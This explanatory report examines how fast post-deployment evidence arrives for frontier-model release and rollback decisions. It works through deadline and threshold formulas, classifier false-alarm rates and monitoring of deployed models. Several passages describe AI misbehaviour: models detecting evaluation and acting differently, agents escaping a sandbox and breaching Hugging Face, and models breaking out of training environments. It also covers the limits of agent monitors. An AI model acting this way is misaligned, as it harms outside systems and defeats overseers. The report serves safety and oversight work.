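# Timeliness of post-deployment evidence for frontier model release and rollback decisions

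## Release, rollback and the delay between a fault and its correction

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers test these models before release and keep learning about them afterwards from usage records, complaints, people who try to make the model misbehave, reports of harm and outside examiners. Post-deployment evidence means any information about a model that exists only because people are using it, inside or outside the company, or that somebody finds after release. Some of it reaches the developer within minutes, and some after months. In the meantime, people keep using the model and a fault in it keeps causing harm, so even a correct finding can come too late to be useful.

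*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can then adapt them to many different tasks. Because of the word "could", the definition covers a model before anyone knows whether the danger is real, and a developer does not yet know this on the day of release.

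### Release in steps

A release decision is a decision to give a model to more people, or to give it more access or tools. In a staged release, the company makes one of these decisions before each step: its own staff use the model first, then selected partners, then a small share of ordinary users, then everyone. The new model's exposure is the share of all traffic it handles at a given moment.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that far less is known about how companies decide on that step than about their public releases. For the later steps, software engineering already has a method called the canary release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey on AI agents (models that act through software tools), describes how exposure rises gradually under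 automated acceptance criteria. Preset triggers, such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls, start a rollback.

A hypothetical service handles 50 million conversations a day, and its new model fails seriously once in 100,000 conversations. The model would cause 500 serious failures a day if it handled every conversation, and five if it handled 1% of them. The limited release protects users, but the developer then has only five failures a day to find among 500,000 conversations.

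### Why tests before release leave faults behind

The developer would probably not have found this fault earlier by testing the model on 10,000 conversations, even if they resembled real use perfectly. The expected number of serious failures in such a test is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none is about 90%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 300,000 test conversations and would have to judge each of them correctly.

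Tests fall well short of resembling real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. Their report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The same input may also produce different outputs each time, so a clean run is weak evidence that a model has no fault. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Ziosi and colleagues add that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its users will. More realistic tests exist, but they are often slow and expensive.

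Some faults do not yet exist when a model is assessed before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, distinguish risks that the assessment missed from risks that arise because a model improves after release, for instance when users connect it to new tools or the developer ships small updates without a fresh assessment. They illustrate the second kind with a fictional Company A, which raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour after a long period of safe use. Programs that let the model work through long tasks on its own had kept stalling at the old limit, but the new one allows them to run. Their use spreads quickly, and journalists eventually discover that political groups are using such programs to destabilise a small country's government. Although the model itself has not changed, raising the limit was a release decision by the definition above.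 A company could easily treat it as a routine product change.

### Deployment corrections

A deployment correction is any change to a model already in use that reduces harm, from a changed system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) to full withdrawal. The framework comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who adapted it from the handling of computer security incidents and had catastrophic risks mainly in mind. Their toolkit works just as well for lesser faults. It has five classes, here in their order:

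| Correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of users or of applications |
| Restrictions on features | Filter outputs, shorten the text that the model can take into account, stop customers from training it further, limit how far it acts on its own |
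| Restrictions on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools, offer only a narrower version |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off, delete it, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

Rollback means withdrawing a model in use or replacing it with an earlier version. Replacing it helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues provide for withdrawing earlier versions too when it is unclear whether they share the fault.

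Developers can combine these measures. In the scenario, Company A restores the old limit on prompts for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Targeted corrections like this are easier to make quickly because they disrupt less. A full shutdown can disable products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anyone depended on either, so these cases are poor guides to how fast a company would withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use every hour.

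The scheme also assumes the developer controls access to the model. Once people can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own machines, the developer can no longer enforce most of these restrictions, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework.

The work of correcting a deployed model can be divided into four stages. In preparation, the developer decides which signs will trigger a correction, who has the authority to order it and what customers will use instead. During monitoring and analysis, it gathers data about the model in use and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it assesses the severity of the incident, makes the correction and warns authorities and customers. In recovery and follow-up, it tests the repair, restores service and investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

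Executing a correction can mean containment, which limits the spread of harm (for example, by disabling an account), or remediation, which removes the cause (perhaps by retraining the model). Remediation takes longer because the repair needs its own tests. A developer can often contain a fault before understanding it, but containment sometimes comes too late, as when a user obtains a pathogen design and passes it on before the developer closes the account.

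### The chain of delays

Between the start of a fault and its correction lie several intervals, and different things slow each of them. Six moments mark them off:

1. The fault begins to affect users.
2. It leaves a trace, such as a complaint or an odd pattern in the logs.
3. Someone able to act notices the trace.
4. The developer confirms that the fault is real.
5. Someone decides on a correction.
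6. The correction takes effect.

Detection delay is the time from when a fault begins to affect users to when someone able to act knows of it (1 to 3). Response time runs from detection until the correction has taken effect, including confirmation and decision (3 to 6). Together they must fit within the decision deadline, the latest time a correction can take effect and still keep harm within a stated limit. The deadline follows from the exposure, the failure rate and the amount of harm the developer will tolerate. A customer who complains about a bad answer has produced a trace, but the detection delay keeps growing while the complaint sits unread.

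Another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues gives times for these steps. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the answers from a fictional "Model D" have nothing to do with the question. Over the next hour, the share rises to about 30%. Only one in ten of these bad answers goes to a person who could mark it as unsatisfactory; the rest go to other software. The company has set service to stop automatically for all but a short list of essential customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

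If everyone who sees a bad answer marks it, and marks on ordinary answers are ignored, only 1.5% of all answers carry a mark when 15% are bad. That is half the limit, so the automatic stop triggers only when 30% of answers are bad, at around 3 a.m. A fault that spoils 15% of answers, rising to 30%, can therefore run for about two hours before the stop. The team on duty then needs until 5 a.m. to discover that something has hijacked customers' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader orders a complete shutdown under the authority of a prepared plan. The response time is almost zero for most customers, but two hours or more for the essential customers, who keep their access and continue to receive bad answers.

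The automatic stop was fast because it skipped confirmation, which is riskier when the signal is less reliable. The sensitivity of a source of evidence is the share of real faults that it reports, and its false alarm rate is how often it reports a fault where there is none. A lower limit would have stopped Model D sooner, but it would also have interrupted service on nights when nothing was wrong. Staff who see too many false alarms start to assume that every alarm is false. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore ties the choice of monitoring method to the consequences of false alarms and late detection, and has the response rise with severity, from additional logging through a pause or a request for human confirmation up to isolating the system. O'Brien and colleagues had similarly recommended a low threshold for mild corrections and a high one for shutdown. A mild step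 that a developer can easily undo needs less confirmation, which shortens the time between detecting a fault and acting on it.

Automated monitoring will not catch every fault. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases. This figure is only a rough indication, because cloud service incidents differ from faults in a model's behaviour. It may well be too low for harm spread thinly over many people, since Sidhu and colleagues think that providers cannot see some incidents of that kind unless those affected report them.

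The intervals are also hard to measure afterwards. The European Commission's reporting template for serious incidents includes a start date, a detection date and an end date, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. The "end" might be the day the developer fixed the system, the day the harm stopped, or the day someone remedied it. These dates can be far apart, so this ambiguity alone could make a comparison of response times across companies badly misleading.

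### Where the evidence comes from

The trace at the second moment of the chain can come from several sources. Usage telemetry is the data that the service records automatically as people use the model, which consists of conversations, tool calls, ratings and flags from classifiers, smaller automated systems that label requests or outputs as harmful or harmless. User complaints are another source, and they helped to bring about OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Incident reports describe harm or near misses after the event. A red-team finding is a fault that people or systems find by deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, often with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Such a finding preceded the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. In a third-party audit, an outside body with agreed access examines a model,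 its safeguards or its developer.

Ziosi and colleagues sort post-deployment data differently, by subject. Model integration and usage data describe where and how a model is used, by sector, region and type of application. Application-level usage data describe what happens when people interact with a product built on the model, and include activity logs, user feedback and reports of flaws. Impact and incident data describe real harms and wider social or economic effects. The review takes these three classes from *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), which focuses mainly on what governments could request from companies.

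A developer looking for a fault will find it soonest in the second class. The first class seldom reveals a fault, but it helps the developer estimate who would suffer from the fault and who would suffer from a rollback. The third class is closest to what the developer ultimately cares about, but it necessarily comes after the harm.

Different companies also tend to hold the different classes. According to Stein and colleagues, the host, which runs the model on its servers, usually has the first, and the maker of the application usually has the second. OpenAI is developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it has both. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, but Duolingo receives the usage data. The host processes the data too, though its customers often expect it to respect their privacy. Rao and colleagues quote an earlier finding that developers do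 not know how people use their models unless the companies that deploy them monitor use and pass the information on. When the companies are separate, a trace of a fault may exist for weeks before anyone who can correct the model sees it. An agreement to share reports might shorten that delay, but better classifiers at the developer would not.

Very little of this material is public. Ziosi and colleagues name Anthropic and OpenAI as developers that have published anonymised, high-level usage statistics, but describe disclosure overall as limited. Researchers otherwise piece together how models are used from surveys, voluntary self-reports and public registers, and the main incident databases depend on voluntary contributions. The situation was similar when Stein and Dunlop (2024) reported in *Safe beyond sale* that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing information with public bodies,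 and that developers and hosts had only partial information themselves. Aggregate usage statistics do not show when a company noticed a fault or when it acted on it, so outsiders who want to know how quickly developers respond must rely largely on accounts of single cases.

### One body of evidence, two decisions

A fault discovered in a deployed model affects both whether to roll it back and the next release decision, whether that is a further step for the same model or the launch of its successor. Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to repeat their risk assessment and update their safeguards whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities appears after deployment. The new assessment can inform both decisions, although they are made on different timescales.

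In the invented service described earlier, the new model is at 1% of traffic. If the developer holds it there for two weeks to wait for better evidence, the fault causes about 70 serious failures. If the developer moves to full exposure at once and the evidence arrives two weeks later, the fault causes about 7,000. The same delay therefore allows about 100 times as many failures at full exposure. An outside audit that takes two months is of little use for deciding whether to roll back a model at full exposure, but it may arrive in time for the launch of the next one.

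Mistakes also differ in their consequences. A false alarm that postpones a release costs the developer some days of sales and keeps users on the older model for that time, while one that causes a rollback takes away a tool people already rely on. A developer can therefore reasonably delay the next step in a release on evidence that would not justify withdrawing the current model.

Developers cannot always delay the next release to collect more evidence. They face pressure from competitors, which O'Brien and colleagues list among the reasons companies may fail to act on what they know. The next version may also contain the fix for a fault in the current one. In that case, the current version keeps failing while developers collect evidence about the new one, so the release decision becomes as urgent as a rollback decision.

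## Working out how late the evidence may arrive

Evidence about a fault arrives in time if the developer can still act on it before the harm becomes unacceptable. To turn this into a number of hours or days, a developer can set a limit on total harm and calculate when a faulty model would reach it. This helps in planning a release, before anyone suspects a particular fault. Once someone does, the developer can compare the downsides of waiting for better evidence with those of rolling back before it arrives.

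### Setting a limit on harm

The decision deadline is the number of failures the developer will tolerate divided by the number that occur each day:

deadline in days = tolerated failures / failures per day

In the invented service, the new model fails seriously 500 times a day at full exposure and 5 times a day at 1%. If the developer will tolerate 100 serious failures in total, a correction must take effect within 4.8 hours at full exposure, or within 20 days at 1%.

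If the developer needs three hours to confirm a fault, decide and switch models, it must learn of the fault within 1.8 hours at full exposure. A weekly summary of complaints would arrive too late at full exposure, but soon enough at 1% exposure. Whether anyone would notice five failures a day depends on the telemetry.

A developer that knows how slow its evidence is can also use the formula to choose the exposure. With the same limit of 100 failures, the highest exposure is 0.2 divided by the number of days between the start of the fault and its correction:

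| Days from fault to correction | Highest exposure within the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 14 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 0.3% |

The limit covers the whole release, so failures at one step reduce the number allowed at later steps. Ten days at 1% exposure produce 50 failures. If the developer then moves to 10% exposure, where the model fails 50 times a day, the release will reach the limit after one day.

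These deadlines are somewhat too generous, because 500 a day is an average. After 4.8 hours at full exposure, the expected number of failures is 100, and the actual number is about as likely to be above that as below. For a 95% chance of staying within the limit, the developer must act when the expected number is about 85, after 4.1 hours at full exposure or 17 days at 1%.

A wrong estimate of the failure rate matters much more. If the model fails ten times as often as estimated, the deadlines shrink to 29 minutes and two days. Failures can also become more frequent as a jailbreak spreads among users. If there are 5 failures on the first day and the daily number doubles, the total is 75 after four days and passes 100 early on the fifth.

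The limit itself is a judgement about acceptable harm, so the formula cannot supply it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing its models' most dangerous capabilities, contains a similar idea without a number. A team may defend its safeguards by arguing that monitoring will stop malicious users "within an acceptable time frame", before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI suggests supporting this argument with target times for human monitors to detect and act on misuse, the monitors' past performance, and the time it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. A team can collect most of this evidence from earlier models before a release.

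### Rolling back while waiting for better evidence

Suppose that users report bad failures in a new model, and that an investigation will settle the matter in d days. The developer can leave the model in use until then or roll it back now. The choice depends on four other quantities:

- p, the probability that the model has the fault
- h, the harm per day if it does
- C, the daily cost of withholding a sound model
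- S, the one-off cost of switching needlessly, away from a sound model and back again

If the developer waits, a faulty model does harm for d days and a sound one costs nothing, so the expected cost is p × h × d. If the developer rolls back now, a faulty model does no further harm. With a sound model, the developer loses d days of its use and pays for the switch, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × (C × d + S). The developer must eventually replace a faulty model either way, so the cost of that switch cancels out.

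Rolling back now is cheaper when

(1 − p) × (C × d + S) < p × h × d

Dividing by d and solving for p gives

p > (C + S/d) / (h + C + S/d)

Let one unit of harm equal five serious failures, so that the fault in the invented service does h = 100 units of harm a day at full exposure. Suppose a day without a sound model is as bad as 50 serious failures (C = 10) and a needless switch is as bad as 100 (S = 20). The threshold is then 30/130, or 0.23, if the evidence takes one day to arrive, and 12/112, or 0.11, if it takes ten.

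A developer that estimates a 15% chance of a fault should therefore wait if the evidence will arrive tomorrow, but roll back if it will take ten days. Over one day, the expected loss is 15 units for waiting and 25.5 for rolling back. Over ten days, it is 150 for waiting and 102 for rolling back.

The longer decisive evidence takes to arrive, the less suspicion is needed to justify acting before it does, because h and C accumulate every day while the developer incurs S only once. S is twice the loss from going without the model for one day, but only a fifth of the loss from going without it for ten. As the wait gets longer, the suspicion threshold falls towards C/(h + C), which is 0.09 here. If S were zero, the threshold would be 0.09 for any wait.

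Solving for d instead gives the longest wait that is worth accepting:

d = (1 − p) × S / (p × h − (1 − p) × C)

| Probability of a fault | Wait beyond which rolling back is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 9% or less | none: waiting is always cheaper |
| 10% | 18 days |
| 15% | 2.6 days |
| 20% | 1.3 days |
| 30% | 15 hours |
| 50% | 5.3 hours |

Developers seldom know exactly when an investigation will end. Suppose it takes one day in nine cases out of ten and 60 days in the tenth. If p is 15%, the expected loss is about 104 units for waiting until the end and about 76 for rolling back at once. Waiting one day, then rolling back if there is still no answer, reduces the expected loss to about 67. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open in this way "option value".

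OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind for training runs, evaluations and similar internal work, but not for models in public use. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Restarting a paused training run is presumably easier than restoring a withdrawn public model, so S is small and, by the formula, the developer should not wait long.

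In at least one case, an alert within about 30 minutes would have left time to act before a breach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI was testing the monitoring on an incident it already knew about, and a different kind of escape might take longer to detect.

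### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not the model stays in use. An audit can continue after a rollback, but new usage data and complaints stop. If the developer is waiting for those, rolling back may postpone the answer indefinitely and keep a sound model out of use for much longer than d days. Leaving the model at 1% exposure keeps some evidence coming and reduces the harm to one unit a day, but failures accumulate 100 times more slowly, so enough evidence may take much longer to arrive.

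It also assumes that the earlier version is free of the fault. If it isn't, h should include only the harm that the rollback prevents. For example, if the old version does 60 units of harm a day and the new one does 100, h is 40, and the thresholds rise to 0.43 for a one-day wait and 0.23 for ten days. If both versions are equally harmful, no level of suspicion justifies a rollback.

Daily harm may also change over time. If it starts at 100 units and doubles each day, a ten-day wait allows a total of 102,300 units, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

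The awaited evidence may be indecisive. If it only raises p from 8% to 12%, the developer has to make the comparison again with a new d, having already accepted the harm of the first wait. So d should be the time until the evidence is good enough to decide on, which may be well after the next report.

Finally, the developer usually has more than two options. Suppose switching off one tool removes 80% of the harm at a fifth of the cost of a full rollback. With ten days to wait, switching off the tool is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 3%, and a full rollback is better than switching off the tool only when p exceeds 32%.

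The correction can be as small as pausing one task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. In ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI admits that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. But a mistaken pause usually delays one user briefly, so it makes sense to pause a task on weaker evidence than a rollback would need.

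### What a mistaken rollback costs

C and S are easy to underestimate. O'Brien and colleagues warn that customers can come to depend on a newly deployed model's abilities. Their products may then work badly or not at all with the previous version, so C probably rises the longer the new model has been in use. S includes the work of retesting those products and explaining two changes to customers instead of none.

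A needless rollback also makes people less willing to believe the next alarm. If this delays the response to the next real fault by half a day, and that fault also does 100 units of harm a day, the needless rollback adds another 50 units of harm. S is then 70 instead of 20, and the thresholds rise to 0.44 for a one-day wait and 0.15 for a ten-day wait. The effect is much smaller for the long wait, so concern about making people distrust later alarms is a better reason to wait a day than to wait a week or two.

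Developers can reduce some of these costs in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that explicitly allow the developer to make deployment corrections, so that customers expect them and can prepare.

The company bears most of C and S, while users and outsiders bear much of h. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a company may hesitate to correct a model. If the company counts only a fifth of the harm, its threshold for a ten-day wait rises from 0.11 to 0.38, so it could follow the formula correctly and still act far too late.

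### Working with rough estimates

Developers can rarely estimate h or p well, and a threshold of 0.11 looks more precise than it is. Estimating p also means combining several sources that differ in reliability. But the developer has to decide anyway, and leaving the model in use is a decision too. It can at least replace each single estimate with a range and check whether the decision changes. In the table below, one quantity changes at a time, and the range for harm is the widest because harm is usually the hardest to estimate:

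| Quantity changed | Threshold, one-day wait | Threshold, ten-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| h = 30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| h = 300 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| C = 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| C = 20 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| S = 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| S = 40 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Suppose the developer puts p between 20% and 30% and has ten days to wait. Rolling back is cheaper in every row except the one with h at 30, where it depends on the exact value of p. The developer can therefore stop debating switching costs and find out whether the harm could be that low. If all three quantities change together, the threshold for ten days can be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Rolling back would still be justified at any of these thresholds if p were 50%, but at none of them if p were 1%.

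For a one-day wait, the same range of p leads to different answers in different rows, but a wrong choice near the threshold adds little loss. With p at 25% and the original values, the loss is 25 units from waiting a day and 22.5 from rolling back, so choosing to wait adds only 2.5 units. Over ten days the losses are 250 and 90, and the same mistake adds 160 units.

### Harm that later evidence cannot prevent

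If the developer can tolerate no failures, the deadline is zero, so the developer needs the evidence before release. Even at 1% exposure, the hypothetical service has a 5% chance of a serious failure within its first 15 minutes. When harm is sudden and irreversible, it may be the first sign of the fault, in which case evidence from use would arrive too late.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk is also plausible, measurable, new compared with existing tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement currently meet all five criteria.

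For these capabilities, OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level opens up qualitatively new ways of causing severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but acknowledges that new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

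A developer could include such a harm in the rollback calculation. If withholding a model for ten days costs $500 million and the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, rolling back is worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe in those ten days exceeds about 0.25%. But nobody can estimate a probability that small from the records of a service where the catastrophe has never happened. It is easier to test whether the model has the abilities that a catastrophe would require. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes this approach, in which companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause development or deployment if the safeguards are missing.

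The latest published version of OpenAI's framework appears to be Version 2, from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the framework's ratings in November, when it gave a small group of vetted customers access to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

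Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, then limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including monitoring, have to stop the requests that Astra doesn't refuse, so even this release depends partly on how fast evidence from use arrives.

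OpenAI has since moved some of the checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public, and accepts that this will slow releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). A model that can break out of its training environment can do harm before developers decide whether to release it.

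*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, objects that the criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm leaves out persuasion, and warns that OpenAI may put off dealing with dangers until it is too late. OpenAI handles persuasion through other means, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Those investigations rely on evidence from use, which seems reasonable if the harm builds slowly enough to be stopped. But the evidence can arrive too late even for slow harm, for example if a model gradually changes people's political views over a year and the studies that would detect this take two. A better test would compare how fast the harm develops with how fast it can be detected and corrected.

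### Published weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but anyone who has downloaded the old version can keep using it. Evidence that arrives after publication may help people protect themselves and inform the next release, but it cannot support an effective rollback. This is why O'Brien and colleagues advise developers of frontier models to keep control over access and to take care when partners hold the weights.

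The remaining decision is whether to publish now or wait for better evidence. Let H be the total harm that a faulty model would do before people stop using the copies. Publishing now has an expected cost of p × H, while waiting d days costs (1 − p) × C × d. Waiting is cheaper when

p > C × d / (H + C × d)

If the fault does 100 units of harm a day and the copies stay in use for two years, H is 73,000. With C at 10 and an audit that takes 60 days, the threshold is 600/73,600, or about 0.8%, so a 1% chance of the fault would justify waiting two months. Slower evidence raises this threshold, to about 1.6% for a 120-day audit, but lowers the threshold for rolling back a hosted model. This is because users of a hosted model are exposed to the fault during the wait, while nobody is exposed to unpublished weights.

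The evidence must also fit the way people will use the weights. OpenAI lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can make earlier reports on its capabilities and safeguards inapplicable, even if the model is already in use. It also suggests that testers train the model further when the weights will be public, since attackers could do the same. Months of safe use through the company's service are weak evidence that publishing the weights would be safe, because the service's filters, monitoring and account bans do not apply to downloaded copies.

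## What usage telemetry can show, and how soon

A model that runs on a company's servers leaves a record of every conversation within seconds, so usage telemetry can be the earliest evidence of a fault in ordinary use. Any delay usually comes later, because a rare fault takes time to occur often enough to notice, and the developer then has to distinguish it from a much larger number of false alarms.

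### What a service records and who may read it

For each exchange, a service can store the prompt, the answer, any tool calls, and what the user did next, such as rating the answer or rephrasing the question. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) similarly describes a completed interaction as a prompt, a response and the feedback that follows. The developer then reduces each interaction to a score, in the simplest case 1 for a serious failure and 0 for anything else, and monitors the sequence of scores for a change.

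Classifiers can score a conversation while it is still going on. Ratings come later, and only from users who choose to give them. The text of the conversation contains the most information, but companies restrict who may read it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small number of authorised staff at Anthropic may read conversations that its systems have flagged for breaking the usage policy.

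These records also expire. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. OpenAI may keep API customers' data for up to 30 days, according to a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies. If a complaint in the seventh week after release reveals a fault, the developer may no longer be able to count how often it happened in the first week.

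### How long a rare failure stays hidden

If a model fails at rate r, the chance that n conversations contain no failure is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. The new model in the invented service fails once in 100,000 conversations, which gives the 300,000 mentioned earlier. At 1% exposure, it handles 500,000 conversations a day:

| Share of conversations checked | Time for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures in that time |
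|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 hours | 3 |
| 10% | 6 days | 30 |
| 3% | 20 days | 100 |
| 1% | 60 days | 300 |

A developer that checks only 3% of conversations may therefore use up its whole limit of 100 failures before it sees one.

The last column would be the same at any exposure, because raising the exposure brings the first sighting sooner but doesn't change how many users have encountered the fault by then. A small exposure reduces the number of failures after detection. If the response takes three hours, the model fails about 62 more times at full exposure, but less than once at 1%.

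Checking everything can take a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own agents uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, SecurityWeek reports. A developer can reduce the work by choosing which conversations to check. OpenAI's LASER method combines classifiers that need little computing with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. If such a method selected a tenth of all conversations and those contained 80% of the failures, the wait would fall from six days to 18 hours.

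A single sighting proves that the model can fail in this way, but gives little idea of how often. At 95% confidence, one failure in 300,000 conversations is compatible with any rate from about one in 12 million to one in 54,000. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the developer would need to see 96 failures, which takes 19 days at 1% exposure. So if the rollback decision depends on the daily harm h, the first sighting may not be enough to make it.

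### Why most flags are false

These times assume that every check is correct. Suppose instead that the developer uses a classifier with 80% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 1% exposure, it catches four of the five failures each day, but it also flags about 500 harmless conversations. Under 1% of its flags are real:

share of flags that are real = 4 / (4 + 500) = 0.8%

Failures are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless conversations produces far more false flags than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. For half of the flags to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only one harmless conversation in 125,000. Changing the exposure does not help, because it changes the number of real and false flags in the same proportion.

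Classifier errors also tend to concentrate in certain subjects. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning sampled conversations were, then compared the ratings with flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of similar conversations, the two agreed fairly well (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of the apparent classifier errors may be errors in the ratings.

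A classifier with an average sensitivity of 80% could therefore be much less sensitive for one kind of conversation. Sensitivity is also hard to measure for rare faults. The classifier in the example misses about one failure per 500,000 conversations, so the developer would have to check about 1.5 million unflagged conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. The developer could plant known failures instead, but this would measure sensitivity only to the kinds of failure somebody thought to plant.

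A second review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose a larger model rereads every flagged conversation and keeps 90% of the real failures and 1% of the false flags. That leaves 3.6 real and 5 false flags a day, so about 42% are real. At three minutes each, people can read these nine conversations in half an hour. Without the second model, reading all 504 would take 25 hours of staff time a day, and at full exposure the developer would need more than 300 full-time reviewers.

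The second review lowers overall sensitivity from 80% to 72%, and it works less well if the same conversations mislead both models. If people read the remaining flags once a day, each flag waits half a day on average. In that half day, the model fails 2.5 times at 1% exposure. At full exposure it fails 250 times, so daily reading is far too slow.

OpenAI has reported a manageable number of alerts from the system that monitors its internal coding agents. Over five months and tens of millions of sessions, about 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, needed human review, according to Ellis (2026) in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. Many of those came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level of severity. These figures measure the reviewers' workload, and the system could still have missed many problems. It also reviewed sessions only after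 they ended, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, so a fault early in a long session could continue until the end.

### Comparing two versions

The old model has faults too. Suppose it fails seriously once in 200,000 conversations, half as often as the new one. The developer can assign users at random to the two versions and compare the number of failures. The usual approach is a fixed-size test, in which the developer chooses the number of conversations in advance and looks at the result once. At a 5% level, the test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs

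n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations. Here n is about 4.7 million, which takes 9.4 days at 500,000 conversations a day. By then, the developer expects to have seen about 47 failures from the new version and 24 from the old.

The test takes longer when the developer counts something less accurate than failures. The same formula, with the classifier and second review from the example, gives these times:

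| What the developer counts | New version, per day | Old version, per day | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every serious failure | 5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Classifier flags | 504 | 502 | about 2,000 |
| Flags left after the second review | 8.6 | 6.8 | 37 |
| Failures that people confirm among those | 3.6 | 1.8 | 13 |

Comparing raw flags would take more than five years, because the difference of two flags a day is hard to detect among 500 false ones. The second review delays each flag by some hours but makes the comparison much faster.

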